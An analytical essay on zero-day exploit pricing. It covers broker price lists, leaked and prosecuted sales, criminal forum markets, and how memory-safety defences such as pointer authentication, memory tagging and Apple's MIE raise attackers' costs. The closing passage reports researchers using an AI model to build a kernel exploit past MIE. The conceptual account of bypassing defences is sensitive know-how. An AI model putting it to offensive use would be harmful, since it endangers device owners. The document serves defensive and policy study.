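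The estimated growth in iPhone exploit prices depends on which type of exploit is counted. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3.5 million for an iOS exploit that ran code remotely and escaped the sandbox, up to $7 million for a zero-click iPhone chain, and up to $9 million for a zero-click chain that arrived by text message. Any of these could be quoted as "the price of an iPhone exploit". Measured from the 2012 price of $250,000, growth is 25 per cent a year using the $3.5 million offer and 35 per cent using the $9 million offer.

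Browser prices have the same problem. Crowdfense's 2024 list offered up to $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome, according to TrendAI's review. The figure of up to $3 million often quoted for Chrome is for a chain against Chrome on a phone. Most people used Chrome on desktop computers in 2012, so the desktop price is the better match for that year's top Chrome price. Using it, the increase is 7.5 times rather than 15, or 18 per cent a year.

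According to the compilation, Crowdfense already offered up to $1.5 million for an exploit against Chrome on Windows in 2019. GBHackers reported the same maximum that year for Windows and macOS generally. The terms of the 2019 and 2024 Chrome offers may have differed, but this is about as close a comparison as the public lists allow. The Chrome price did not rise in those five years, so it fell after inflation, while Crowdfense's iPhone price more than doubled. The increase that newspapers reported in 2024 was largely due to higher prices for phone exploits.

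The buyers also changed. The 2012 chart relied partly on the Grugq, a pseudonymous middleman in Bangkok who arranged sales to government customers and kept 15 per cent. He told Greenberg that the seller of an exploit could sell only one licence. Zerodium, by contrast, charged customers at least $500,000 a year for access to its vulnerabilities, according to Paganini, and Exodus charged subscribers from $200,000 a year. A broker that can sell access to one exploit to several customers can offer the researcher more than a single customer would, even if the exploit is no harder to write.

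The buyers' locations may also affect prices. The Grugq said that Western governments paid the most, and that China's market was "very depressed" because so many hackers there sold only to their own government. Zerodium was based in Washington, Crowdfense is based in the United Arab Emirates, and Operation Zero is Russian, so a trend line through their offers combines prices from separate markets.

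New brokers often made the largest jumps in advertised prices. When Crowdfense launched its first programme, Apple World Today described its $3 million offer as the highest public price for such tools; Zerodium's top offer was then $1.5 million. In late 2022 Operation Zero offered $1.5 million for an exploit against the messaging app Signal, which Cyware's *New Exploit Broker on the Scene Pays Premium for Signal App Zero-Days* (2022) described as more than triple Zerodium's "relatively stable" price. A new broker needs researchers to hear of it, and a record offer brings free publicity. The offers may still have been genuine, and Zerodium and Crowdfense each raised their own prices later, but part of the rise in advertised prices reflects firms entering the market.

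### When Android cost more than the iPhone

In 2012 the top iPhone price was about four times the top Android price. Greenberg reported that iOS exploits were priced higher partly because Apple's security features were "significantly tougher". The Grugq told him that most agencies could develop Android attacks themselves, while attacks that got into an iPhone were rare. On Zerodium's first list, an iPhone exploit was worth five times as much as an Android exploit, if the $500,000 figure is right.

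In September 2019, Zerodium began offering more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits. Its Android price had risen 25-fold in less than four years, and its iPhone price only fourfold. The compilation attributes the change to stronger defences in Android, such as sandboxing, whereas Bekrar had pointed to a glut of iPhone exploits. Which explanation is right matters to iPhone owners, because a glut of working exploits puts them at risk.

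Neither explanation fits all of Zerodium's changes that month. According to the compilation, the firm raised its offer for a zero-click attack through iMessage from $1 million to $1.5 million. It would have had little reason to do so if researchers had been offering it too many of every kind of iPhone exploit, so any surplus was probably concentrated in other routes into the phone.

The reversal was also confined to one broker. In 2019 Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for either an iPhone or an Android chain, and in 2024 it offered up to $7 million for an iPhone chain and $5 million for an Android chain. Android may have overtaken the iPhone in 2019 and fallen behind again within five years, or the two brokers may have had different customers and different stocks of unsold exploits.

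### The 2020 pause and the end of Zerodium's list

In May 2020 Zerodium announced that it would stop buying iOS exploits for Safari remote code execution, sandbox escape and local privilege escalation for the next two to three months because researchers had sent it too many. These are the three parts of the usual exploit chain. Zerodium also expected prices to fall for one-click iPhone chains without persistence.

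This is the opposite of the pattern people usually read into price lists. Researchers were finding so many flaws in a well-defended phone that Zerodium, the best-known buyer, did not want any more of some kinds. During those weeks, a researcher could not have sold it a new Safari exploit, however much the exploit had cost to develop. Yet the headline offer of $2 million for a zero-click iPhone chain did not change. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* notes that prices can fall when a class of exploit is oversupplied, but a list of maximum prices may not show the fall.

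Clive Robinson, a reader commenting on Schneier's post about the 2019 price rise, suggested one possible reason for such swings. He argued that researchers who use similar tools and methods look for the same classes of flaw, so they exhaust the easy finds in those classes and leave others almost untouched. A high price may then mean that researchers have found most of the easy flaws that current tools can reveal, and a new technique that opens another class could quickly create a surplus of exploits. Robinson had no data for this, but it would explain how iPhone exploits could be scarce one year and abundant the next without Apple's security having become much worse.

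Zerodium closed in 2025, and TrendAI includes its prices only as a historical reference. Zerodium's last known list offered $2.5 million for an Android chain and $2 million for an iPhone chain. Its best iPhone price had not changed since January 2019, while Crowdfense's had risen from $3 million to $7 million. Zerodium's prices alone suggested that attacking an iPhone had become slightly cheaper in real terms, while Crowdfense's suggested a large increase.

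Operation Zero's offers are even more erratic. According to the compilation, the firm cut its price for a phone chain from $20 million to $2.5 million between September 2023 and August 2025. If price tracked the cost of attack, phones would have become eight times easier to break into in two years. 9to5Mac, relaying TechCrunch, noted that the war in Ukraine and the resulting sanctions might have inflated the first figure. In August 2025, Advanced Security Solutions was advertising $20 million for tools that could hack any smartphone. The two brokers' prices for roughly the same capability therefore differed by a factor of eight, which is more than Crowdfense's or Zerodium's iPhone prices rose over the entire period in which each firm published them.

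### What a reader can take from the lists

The lists are most reliable for orders of magnitude. In 2012 the highest prices for a phone exploit were in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. By 2024 the top offers from Zerodium, Crowdfense and Operation Zero for a zero-click chain were in the millions or tens of millions. Neither inflation nor a change in terms explains an increase that large, so serious buyers were probably willing to pay much more for the best phone exploits in 2024 than in 2012. How much more is uncertain, because these are maximum prices. Dr Smeets, a researcher, told Tech Monitor that outsiders can hardly know what brokers actually pay.

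A price list also ranks targets at a given moment. In the Crowdfense prices that TrendAI collected in April 2026, phone exploits were well ahead of everything else. Crowdfense offered up to $1.5 million for a full chain against desktop Chrome, $1 million for a zero-click attack on Windows, $100,000 for remote control of a Cisco or Fortinet firewall, and $50,000 for remote control of a home router. Zerodium's last list also had phones at the top and the same kinds of targets at the bottom, but it offered twice as much for the Windows attack as for Chrome, the reverse of Crowdfense's order.

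Even where the price lists agree, their ranking of targets reflects demand as well as difficulty. Greenberg explained that an exploit for Apple's Mac computers might sell for only a fraction of the price of a Windows exploit because fewer people used Macs. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and similar devices, which sit between an organisation's network and the internet, are underpriced for the access they provide. One such exploit can give access to hundreds of organisations, yet it sells for a fraction of the price of a phone chain. A low price for these exploits may mean that the devices are easy to break into, that buyers have plenty of substitutes, or that few researchers ask for more.

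The direction of change is the weakest of the three. Advertised prices for phone exploits rose a great deal between 2012 and 2019, and more slowly from 2019 to 2024. Crowdfense's did not change between 2024 and 2026. Phones getting steadily harder to attack would produce that pattern, but so would growing demand for more complete products, and the price lists alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

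## What buyers pay, and what moves prices besides security

Price lists do not contain the sums that buyers paid, or cases in which a price moved although the software stayed the same. Both are needed to separate the effect of better security from the effect of demand, and both are scarce because most buyers and sellers keep their deals secret. The paid prices that have become public come from a researcher who wrote about his own sale, a leaked email archive, a criminal prosecution and a few well-sourced news reports. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists many of them but warns that these are mostly the deals in which secrecy failed, so they may not be typical.

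### Charlie Miller's Linux flaw

In the summer of 2005 Charlie Miller, who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency (NSA), found a flaw in a program that runs on many Linux servers. *Now you can SELL security flaw* (Greenberg, 2007) identifies the program as Samba, which shares files between computers. Miller's own account, *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (2007), describes his attempt to sell the flaw and gives dates.

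Miller first had to settle a dispute with the NSA over whether the flaw was classified, which took until July 2006. A friend with government contacts then offered the flaw to several agencies in return for a tenth of the proceeds. One organisation offered $10,000. Graham Cluley's *Google and Microsoft can’t outbid the US govt* recounts that another told Miller to name his own price. He asked for $80,000, and the official agreed so quickly that Miller concluded he had asked for too little.

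The agency would pay the $80,000 only if the exploit worked against a particular version of Linux, and it did not yet work there. Miller handed it over, and two weeks later the agency was still testing it. He grew nervous and accepted $50,000 without that condition. The cheque arrived in September 2006. His friend's share would have left him $45,000.

These figures are very weak evidence of how hard Samba was to break. One buyer valued the flaw at $10,000 and another at $80,000 or more, and the final price depended on one official's eagerness and the seller's nerves. Finding the flaw took an evening, which few people could have managed, and selling it took more than a year. Miller thought he might have misjudged the fair price by a factor of ten or more. The estimates he could gather for a flaw in Internet Explorer ranged from $5,000 to $250,000.

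### Hacking Team's purchases

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In 2015 somebody broke into its systems and published its emails, which Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, used to reconstruct its dealings with exploit sellers. Many sellers dealt only with governments, so the company had to rely on smaller suppliers. One was Vitaliy Toropov, a Russian freelancer who sold it exploits for Flash, the Adobe program that then played video and animation in most browsers.

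| Date | Price | Payment | What happened to the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | $45,000 | $20,000, $15,000 and $10,000, monthly | Adobe patched the flaw in April 2015 |
| January 2014 | $40,000 | $20,000, $10,000 and $10,000, monthly | Adobe did not know of the flaw until the leak |
| April 2015 | $39,000 | 60%, 20% and 20%, monthly | Adobe patched the flaw within a month |
| May 2015 | Free | Replacement under the April warranty | Adobe did not know of the flaw until the leak |

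Before the first purchase, Hacking Team had three days to check that the exploit worked as Toropov had promised. Later instalments were due only if Adobe had not yet patched the flaw. For the third sale, Toropov wanted all the money at once and in return offered a replacement if a patch came within two months. The company kept the instalment terms, but Toropov supplied the replacement anyway. Hacking Team therefore got four exploits for at most $124,000, an average of at most $31,000 each.

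This is a rare record of one buyer paying one seller for the same kind of product several times. The price fell by 13 per cent in about eighteen months. Flash may have become slightly easier to attack, but Toropov may also have been charging a regular customer less. He told Hacking Team that Adobe never looked for flaws similar to the ones it fixed. The first two flaws were so alike that Hacking Team feared one patch would remove both, but Adobe fixed the first and missed the second.

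Hacking Team also bought an exploit for Adobe Reader from the American broker Netragard for $80,500, down from an initial price of $100,000. In testing, Hacking Team found that the exploit did not work on Windows 8.1. Netragard replied that it had never promised Windows 8.1 support, and the developer offered to add it for another $30,000. The price of a Reader exploit could therefore have differed by more than a third depending on which versions of Windows the buyer's targets used.

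In 2014 Hacking Team tried to avoid brokers' prices by paying for a researcher's time. It believed that firms such as the French seller VUPEN bought most of their exploits and passed on the cost. At a conference in Singapore it met Eugene Ching, who had a promising attack on Windows. It agreed to pay him about $60,000 for a year's work and added a bonus of about $20,000 when he delivered an exploit that raised an attacker's privileges on Windows versions up to 8.1. Netragard charged roughly $90,000 to $120,000 for non-exclusive use of a comparable exploit, which Netragard could then sell to other buyers.

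Hacking Team's payment to Ching is the closest figure in these emails to a production cost, and a broker with two customers could have collected more than twice as much. But the $80,000 leaves out part of the research, because Ching had shown that his attack worked before the contract began. A contact had also quoted him about $15,000 for a missing component, and it is unclear from the emails whether he bought it or wrote his own.

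### An iPhone for the FBI, and eight stolen exploits

In March 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C from its investigation of the San Bernardino shooting. The seller was Azimuth Security, an Australian firm that Mark Dowd helped to run. The compilation takes these details from a 2021 Washington Post report. The sum falls between Zerodium's top iPhone offers of November 2015 ($500,000) and September 2016 ($1.5 million), but Zerodium wanted attacks that worked from a distance, while the FBI already had the phone. The FBI also had a single urgent case and few people to ask, so its payment is a guide to what that access was worth to the FBI that month.

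Azimuth later became part of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes exploits for the United States and its closest allies. Peter Williams, Trenchant's general manager, stole eight of its exploits and sold them to the Russian broker Operation Zero for about $1.3 million in total. A US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. These facts come from the compilation, which cites a US Justice Department press release. According to the compilation, the $35 million figure that some people took for the price was a claim about the tools' value.

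Operation Zero had publicly offered up to $20 million for an attack on a phone, and Williams received an average of $162,500 for each exploit. The compilation treats the ratio of these figures, more than 120, as the gap between advertised and paid prices, but this comparison is unsound.

The $20 million offer was for a full chain, whereas the eight exploits may have been components, and several may have belonged to one chain. If all eight had made up a single chain, its price would have been $1.3 million, or 6.5 per cent of the offer. Some of the sales may also have come before that offer, which Operation Zero announced in September 2023. Its earlier public offers had gone no higher than $200,000, and Williams's average price was 81 per cent of that. The compilation dates his sales only to the years from 2020 to 2025, and 2020 cannot be right, because the compilation also dates the broker's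 founding to 2021.

Williams was also an unusual seller, because he had not paid to develop the exploits and could not offer them openly to a rival buyer without revealing the theft. Operation Zero took the risk that Trenchant would notice and have the flaws fixed. Either his position or that risk would lower the price, even if the software were extremely hard to break. The $1.3 million may also be less than Operation Zero agreed to pay. One contract that Williams signed in December 2023 was worth $2 million, and the balance may have been due in instalments or depended on further work.

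### Do brokers pay 30 to 70 per cent of their maximum?

According to the compilation, brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 per cent of their advertised maximum, a rule it credits to the 2022 study by Dellago, Simpson and Woods. It uses the Williams case as an example, but the average of $162,500 in that case is less than 1 per cent of the $20 million advertised maximum, which contradicts the rule.

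The other documented sales cannot confirm the rule either. Miller got 62.5 per cent of his asking price, and Hacking Team paid 80.5 per cent of Netragard's. In both sales, the buyer bargained down the seller's price, whereas the rule concerns the ceiling that a buyer names. The compilation also lists a completed sale by the broker Vulnerabilities Brokerage International of a Windows exploit whose price came down from $150,000 to $95,000. Tsyrklevich found that this deal probably never closed, because the emails about it stopped before testing began and the broker later listed the exploit as still available.

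Testing the rule would require both a broker's published maximum and the price that broker paid for a product that met the same terms, and we don't have both for any of these sales. The range is plausible, because few exploits meet every condition attached to a maximum price, but it is not reliable enough to estimate paid prices from a price list.

### Richer buyers, fewer buyers

Hacking Team's trouble buying exploits shows how much a buyer's identity affects what it can get. VUPEN told the company that good exploits cost about $100,000 each and were not worth selling to Hacking Team's customers for $50,000. VUPEN would sell iPhone exploits only to certain customers, presumably well-funded government agencies. Hacking Team suspected that its British-German competitor Gamma had a better deal, with a constantly restocked set of zero-days. VUPEN's exploits attacked the same software whoever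 bought them, so the difference lay in the customers.

American demand has long been strong. In 2013 the NSA budgeted $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities, according to a leaked document cited in the compilation. That was enough for about 100 to 600 exploits at the prices of the time, which the compiler put at $40,000 to $250,000. The Grugq, the middleman behind the 2012 Forbes chart, earned roughly 80 per cent of his revenue from American buyers because they paid more.

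American buyers' requirements can also raise prices without any change in the software. DeSombre Bernsen (2025), in *Crash exploit and burn*, found that US procurement relies too heavily on costly, "exquisite" zero-days because it favours large contractors and demands very high accuracy, trust and stealth. Chinese agencies use many smaller contracts and keep exploits in service longer, including after a patch exists. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, summarises her account of how elite Chinese teams use an exploit first and then pass it to other groups, often after it has been detected. An American agency that retires an exploit on detection has to buy a replacement sooner.

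Buyers also have alternatives to exploits. Leaked files from the Chinese contractor i-Soon put the price of breaking into an email inbox at $10,000 to $75,000, and the price of compromising Vietnam's economy ministry at about $55,000. A government that only wants a person's email has little reason to pay millions for control of their phone. These cheap alternatives can hold down the price of an exploit even if it is hard to write.

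At the other end of the market, the number of buyers may be tiny because sellers turn most of them away. Ellis reports that Dowd said in a 2026 interview that his former company took on new customers only by word of mouth, through existing customers it trusted. Membership of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) was not enough, and the company also had to be satisfied with how a buyer would protect and use the exploit. A seller with such rules gives up the highest bid to reduce the risk that a careless buyer will expose the exploit.

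Political isolation can push prices in either direction. A buyer that many researchers will not or legally cannot deal with has to offer more. That would help explain the $20 million offer from Operation Zero, whose customers are all Russian, but not its later cut to $2.5 million, when Russia was still under sanctions. Perhaps the supply of exploits had improved, or the firm had never expected to pay $20 million. In March 2025 Operation Zero advertised up to $4 million for a full chain against the messaging app Telegram, whereas in 2017 Zerodium had put Telegram in the same $500,000 tier as WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage. The two offers were not for identical products, but the later one suggests a customer with a particular interest in Telegram users.

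A seller who cannot reach foreign buyers has to accept less. From 2018 the Chinese government stopped the country's researchers from entering Pwn2Own, an international hacking contest, and they competed in China's own Tianfu Cup instead. That year a researcher won $200,000 there for a chain of exploits that attacked an iPhone through its browser, while Zerodium was offering up to $1 million for an iPhone attack that needed a click. The chain worked outside the contest too, since it was later used against Uyghurs. A contest prize and a broker's maximum offer pay for different things, but the gap fits the Grugq's earlier remark that prices in China were depressed.

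The Tianfu Cup's total prize money then fell from $1.88 million in 2021 to about $140,000 in 2023, according to the compilation. The organisers had cancelled the 2022 contest and brought it back in a more secretive form, and researchers in China had few lawful alternatives. The fall is therefore not evidence that phones became easier to attack.

### Exclusivity and rediscovery

Toropov sold his Flash exploits to Hacking Team non-exclusively, which left him free to sell the same code to others. He charged about three times as much for an exclusive sale. Vulnerabilities Brokerage International asked $105,000 for exclusive use of a Firefox exploit and $84,000 for non-exclusive, a premium of only 25 per cent. On a criminal forum in 2024, a seller asked one bitcoin for exclusive rights to a firewall exploit and half a bitcoin for non-exclusive rights.

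Tsyrklevich takes Toropov's high premium for exclusivity as a sign that Toropov resold his exploits often, because a seller who gives up several later sales wants compensation for them. At that premium, the exploit that Hacking Team bought for $45,000 in 2013 would have cost about $135,000 as an exclusive sale. Someone who compares a non-exclusive sale in one year with an exclusive offer in another could therefore find a threefold price rise that has nothing to do with security.

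Exclusivity is also hard to enforce. Miller points out that a researcher who sells the information still knows it and could sell it again or report it to the maker under another name. The buyer would struggle to prove this. Dave Aitel, whose company Immunity bought vulnerabilities, said of the risk, "Sometimes we get burnt, sometimes not." A trusted seller can charge more, and Miller believed his own sale went through only because his personal contacts made the buyer trust him.

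Even an honest seller cannot stop someone else from finding the flaw. In January 2007 Miller tried to help an acquaintance sell a vulnerability in Microsoft PowerPoint. He guessed it might bring $50,000 from a government or $20,000 from a company. Offers were as low as $5,000, and a security company that had started at $8,000 eventually agreed to $12,000. Before the sale could go through, 24 days after the flaw was discovered, Miller learned that Microsoft had released a patch, which made the exploit almost worthless.

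The usual measurement of this risk comes from a 2017 RAND Corporation study. Exploits in the stockpile it examined lasted about seven years on average, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, and other people found about 5.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities within a year. If that rate held steady, the chance that someone else would find a given vulnerability would be 25 per cent within five years but only 1 per cent within two months.

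Toropov's warranty lasted two months, and he had to honour it on his third sale. One case doesn't disprove RAND's seven-year average, but a popular target such as Flash probably attracted far more researchers than most of the software in RAND's sample. Ellis thinks the seven-year figure almost certainly overstates how long exploits last in 2026. If he is right, buyers should now pay less for an exploit that costs the same to develop, or ask for stronger guarantees.

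### Instalments, commissions and upkeep

A patch can make an exploit useless at any time, so buyers spread their payments. Maor Shwartz, who founded the brokerage Q-recon, described its terms in a talk at the 2019 Black Hat conference. The researcher got no advance. The buyer had about 14 days to validate the exploit, after which it paid part of the price, then the rest over three to six months. For deals under $100,000, the buyer paid in full once the exploit was validated.

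These terms make a headline price larger than the sum a seller can expect. Suppose a buyer agrees to $100,000, pays half at once and the rest in four monthly instalments of $12,500, and stops paying if the maker patches the flaw. With a probability p of a patch in any month, the expected payment is:

E = 50,000 + 12,500 × [(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + (1 − p)³ + (1 − p)⁴]

If p is 10 per cent, E is about $88,700. If quicker patching raises p to 20 per cent, E falls to about $79,500, although the contract price is still $100,000. A researcher who notices the change will ask for a higher headline price to make up the difference. Quicker patching can therefore raise the agreed price while making the exploit worth less to the buyer.

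Brokers also take a commission. Shwartz's firm charged 17 per cent on sales to companies and 15 per cent on sales to governments. The Grugq, who also charged 15 per cent, arranged the sale of an iPhone exploit to an American government contractor for $250,000 in 2012, which would have left the developer $212,500. Ellis gives this commission as one reason why a broker's price list differs from what sellers earn. But a list such as Zerodium's gave the sum that the researcher would receive, so a commission would widen the gap between that sum and what the final customer paid. It could not explain why a researcher received less than the advertised price.

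Resellers of finished spyware can add much more. NSO Group sold Pegasus to a reseller for $5.5 million, and the reseller contracted to supply it to Ghana's communications regulator for $8 million, a markup of 45 per cent. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts*, a 2026 study of such intermediaries, warns that they undermine transparency and accountability. They also make it unclear which of several prices to treat as the exploit's when measuring security.

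An exploit still needs maintenance after it is sold. Dowd has argued since a 2022 conference talk that people badly underestimate the cost of this work. Any update to a phone's software may break an exploit, even if the maker has not found the underlying flaw, so someone has to keep testing and repairing the exploit. Ellis writes that on the best-defended targets, the cost of maintenance exceeds that of discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months.

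He gives the example of a chain that costs $7 million to buy and $200,000 a month to maintain, or $14.2 million over three years. A second chain at the same price that needed only occasional repairs would cost little more than $7 million over the same period. If sellers begin to include upkeep in the price, prices will rise even though the first break-in is no harder. But if upkeep increases because makers change their software more often, the higher price does reflect better defence, and a buyer's invoice may not show which of these caused the increase.

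### Leased access

Many customers pay for shared access to exploits instead of buying them outright. Around 2011 the American company Endgame offered a package of 25 zero-days a year for $2.5 million, or $100,000 each, a price that depended on subscribers sharing the cost. Hacking Team's customers likewise paid for access to a portal of exploits, and the company had about 70 government clients between 2003 and 2015. A Flash exploit that cost the company $45,000 could have served many of these clients, so each could have paid far less than that for it.

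When exploits are leased, the price per target can fall without the phones becoming easier to hack. Under NSO's leaked price list from 2016, a customer paid $500,000 for installation and $650,000 to spy on ten phones, either iPhones or Android devices. Another 100 targets cost $800,000. The average price was therefore $115,000 per target for ten targets and less than $18,000 for 110, although the exploits were the same.

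The list also charged the same for an iPhone as for an Android phone. Zerodium's first price list, less than a year earlier, had probably priced the iPhone far above Android. NSO may have found both phones about equally costly to attack, or it may have based its prices on what governments would pay to watch a person, whichever phone that person carried. Lease prices alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. An owner who leases out an exploit can also keep earning from it for as long as it works, and so may refuse a purchase offer that Toropov would have found generous.

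### Prices as advertising

Publishing a high maximum price costs a broker little if few sellers can claim it. Crowdfense's 2024 programme had a total budget of $30 million, so four purchases at its top iPhone price would have used up nearly all of it. Zerodium reportedly spent between $1 million and $3 million a month on exploits in 2019, so one Android chain at its top price of $2.5 million could have taken about 0.8 to 2.5 months of spending. Neither firm could have routinely bought chains at its top price, so most of their purchases must have been cheaper.

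Zerodium reportedly spent between $400,000 and $600,000 a month in 2015. Over the next four years, its spending rose several-fold and its top iPhone price rose fourfold, roughly as expected if it bought about as many exploits at higher prices. The spending figures confirm that its customers put in more money, which a price list could not show, but they are equally consistent with rising costs and rising demand.

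Sellers also advertise prices. Tsyrklevich warns that developers have an incentive to name high prices and that many exploits in brokers' catalogues never sell. Netragard's catalogue for 2014 and 2015 listed a Flash exploit with a sandbox escape for $215,000 and another for $105,000. Hacking Team considered the $105,000 exploit but bought one from Toropov for less than half as much, partly because his also worked on Apple computers. An average of the catalogue's Flash prices would have overstated what Hacking Team was paying for Flash exploits, and would not have shown that Apple compatibility influenced its choice.

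### Prices and attacks in a criminal market

Criminals who attack ordinary computers in large numbers buy different goods at much lower prices. Allodi collected advertisements posted between July 2010 and April 2017 on the Russian forum he studied. He searched for the public reference numbers of known vulnerabilities, read 194 discussions with about 3,000 posts, and left out sellers whom other members had reported as cheats. He found 89 exploits for 57 vulnerabilities, sold in 38 packages. He excluded zero-days, which criminals seldom use in mass attacks.

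Most exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. The median price was $3,000 for a package of standalone exploits, $1,250 for malicious software with a built-in exploit, and $400 to rent an exploit kit. Over the period, rental prices for kits fell, while the price of malicious software with built-in exploits rose. Standalone Flash exploits averaged about $570, while Hacking Team paid Toropov $39,000 to $45,000 for Flash flaws that Adobe did not know about. Most of that difference was due to the flaws being secret.

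Exploits for known flaws lost value as they aged, at a rate that depended on the software. Allodi estimated that a Java exploit twice as old as another would cost about 61 per cent less. The drop was only about 5 per cent for Microsoft's products and almost zero for Adobe's. Only five of the 39 exploits in this calculation were for Java, so the Java estimate is fragile. The smaller drops for Microsoft and Adobe would make sense if people take a long time to update Windows and Adobe programs, which keeps old exploits useful.

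Later surveys suggest that the goods on criminal forums have changed. *Dark deals unveiling the underground market of exploits* counted about 550 exploits offered in 2023 and 2024. The average price was around $100,000 for remote code execution, the same as Kaspersky's figure, and $60,000 for privilege escalation. Unlike Allodi's figures, these averages include zero-days, and the accompanying paper notes that sellers often gave incomplete or fabricated proof. The survey attributes differences in price to the uniqueness of the offer, the type of exploit, the importance and prevalence of the target, the number of sales and the seller's reputation. Of these factors, only the type of exploit has much to do with how hard the attack is to build. The market for old flaws may have changed less. Trend Micro found that forum users typically offered $2,000 for an n-day exploit, close to the median price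 of Allodi's individual exploits.

Allodi's most useful result concerns what happened after a sale. He checked 78 of the exploits against records from the security company Symantec, which had detected 66 of them in large-scale attacks. He then estimated how the odds of such an attack varied with three things: the number of replies to the advertisement (A), the price of the package in dollars (P) and the severity of the flaw. With N equal to 1 if the flaw was less than critical and 0 otherwise, his fullest model is:

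log(odds of attack) = 6.75 + 1.10 log(A) − 1.01 log(P) − 2.41 N

The logarithms are natural. Among otherwise similar exploits, doubling the price roughly halves the odds that Symantec saw the exploit in mass attacks, and doubling the number of replies slightly more than doubles those odds. Symantec had seen mass attacks using 93 per cent of the exploits for critical flaws, compared with 62 per cent of the others.

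Allodi reports a correlation in a small sample, in which Symantec had missed only 12 exploits, and does not claim to have shown a cause. Buyers of expensive exploits may have used them quietly against a few victims, which the data would not capture. Lively discussion of an exploit may have attracted attackers, or people may have discussed it because attackers were already using it successfully.

If price does deter attackers, though, a rise in price could protect owners of unpatched computers from mass attacks even if the software hasn't improved. A criminal who needs to recover $8,000 has fewer profitable uses for an exploit than one who paid $400, whether the extra money paid for difficult programming or added to the seller's profit. The rise would offer far less protection to someone like Eltantawy, the Egyptian politician, because a government that wants one person's messages doesn't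 need the attack to make money.

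## What hardening does to attackers' costs and choices

Higher prices can reflect better security or stronger demand, and neither the price lists nor the few known sales show which, so it helps to look at the attackers' work directly. Most hardening makes each flaw less useful without removing it, so attackers need more flaws, or rarer ones, to get the same result.

### What each defence blocks

Many exploits rely on *memory corruption*, in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. In a *buffer overflow*, the program writes more data into a space than the space can hold, and the excess overwrites whatever lies next to it. In a *use-after-free*, the program keeps using memory it has already released, after the system has put something else there. Attackers who can choose what goes into that memory can often take over the program.

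Sandboxing does not prevent this, but it means attackers need another flaw in a part of the system that the sandboxed program can still reach. Makers have been reducing what it can reach. According to Apple, the iPhone process that displays web pages no longer has direct access to thousands of connection points elsewhere in the system. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) found that each browser sandbox escape they identified in 2025 exploited a component of a particular operating system or chip, such as the graphics software for Qualcomm's processors, so none would have worked on every device. An attacker who wants to reach all kinds of phone therefore needs several escapes.

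Pointer authentication, which Apple introduced in 2018 with its A12 chip, protects the addresses that determine which code a program runs next. The chip attaches a cryptographic signature to each address and checks the signature before using the address. If an attacker overwrites an address without supplying a valid signature, the program crashes. To do more than crash it, the attacker must get around the check or do damage by changing data alone.

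Apple then changed iOS to keep different types of data in separate areas of memory, in the kernel with iOS 15 and in applications with iOS 17. This makes it much harder for attackers to fill a freed space with the type of data they want.

*Memory tagging* works on a finer scale. The system gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and the chip allows access only to requests with the same tag. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, which stops an overflow from spilling into the next one. The system also changes a piece's tag when it reuses the piece, which stops a use-after-free. The original design, published by the chip designer Arm in 2019, has sixteen possible tags, so a blind guess succeeds about one time in sixteen, and an exploit that needs three correct guesses succeeds about once in 4,096 attempts. Each wrong guess crashes the application and leaves a record that may expose the attack.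 Attackers who want reliability have to find out the tags first, which researchers have shown is possible on Google's Pixel phones.

Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a defence of the same name (MIE) that combines the separate memory areas, a stricter form of tagging and measures to keep the tags secret. MIE came out in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air and covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes. The chip checks every request immediately, whereas Arm's design also allows a mode that reports violations late, which gives attackers a moment to act. An overflow that stays within a single piece of memory can still get past MIE, because the whole piece has the same tag. Apple calls such flaws extremely rare, and few would lead to a complete exploit.

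Google added two further defences to its Chrome browser, MiraclePtr and the V8 sandbox. MiraclePtr checks whether any part of the program still refers to a piece of memory before allowing its reuse. This makes many use-after-free flaws useless to attackers, who must then find another type of flaw or a part of Chrome that MiraclePtr does not cover. When Google introduced it in 2022, it expected to protect about half of the use-after-free flaws in Chrome's main process. The V8 sandbox, which left its experimental stage in 2024, confines the JavaScript engine's data to a reserved region of memory. An attacker who corrupts that data needs another flaw to get out of the region before starting on Chrome's ordinary sandbox.

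### Longer chains

The attackers who targeted Eltantawy's iPhone in 2023 used three vulnerabilities. DarkSword, a kit that several groups used against iPhones from November 2025, exploited six and needed five for any one phone, including one that served only to get past pointer authentication. Two chains from different developers are too few to show a trend, but Charrier and colleagues also found that several chains discovered in 2025 had three or more links, which they attribute partly to better defences.

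A longer chain also tends to wear out sooner, because one patch is enough to break it. At RAND's rate of rediscovery, 5.7 per cent of flaws a year, and if the discoveries are independent, the chance that somebody finds at least one of the n flaws in a chain within a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.057)ⁿ

The result is 16 per cent for three flaws and 25 per cent for five. The true risk for iPhones is probably higher, because so many people study them. Attackers may also need to replace more than the broken link. Apple says that MIE leaves them with fragile chains, and that when one step fails they often cannot reuse the rest and have to start again with new flaws.

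### Tests of the newest defences

Apple's own attack team worked on MIE from 2020 to 2025. It took exploit chains that attackers had used against iPhones and tried to adapt them to the new protections. Apple reports results for six chains, and the team could not rebuild any of them, even by substituting new flaws for the blocked ones. It also tried recent flaws that it thought most likely to survive MIE, with the same result. The results are strong, but Apple's staff chose the tests, and none of the six chains had been designed to beat MIE.

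In May 2026 the security company Calif announced a kernel exploit that got past MIE on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) quotes the company's timeline, in which a researcher found the flaws on 25 April and the team, helped by an AI model, had a working exploit by 1 May. Calif added that MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof" and that attackers with the right vulnerabilities can evade it.

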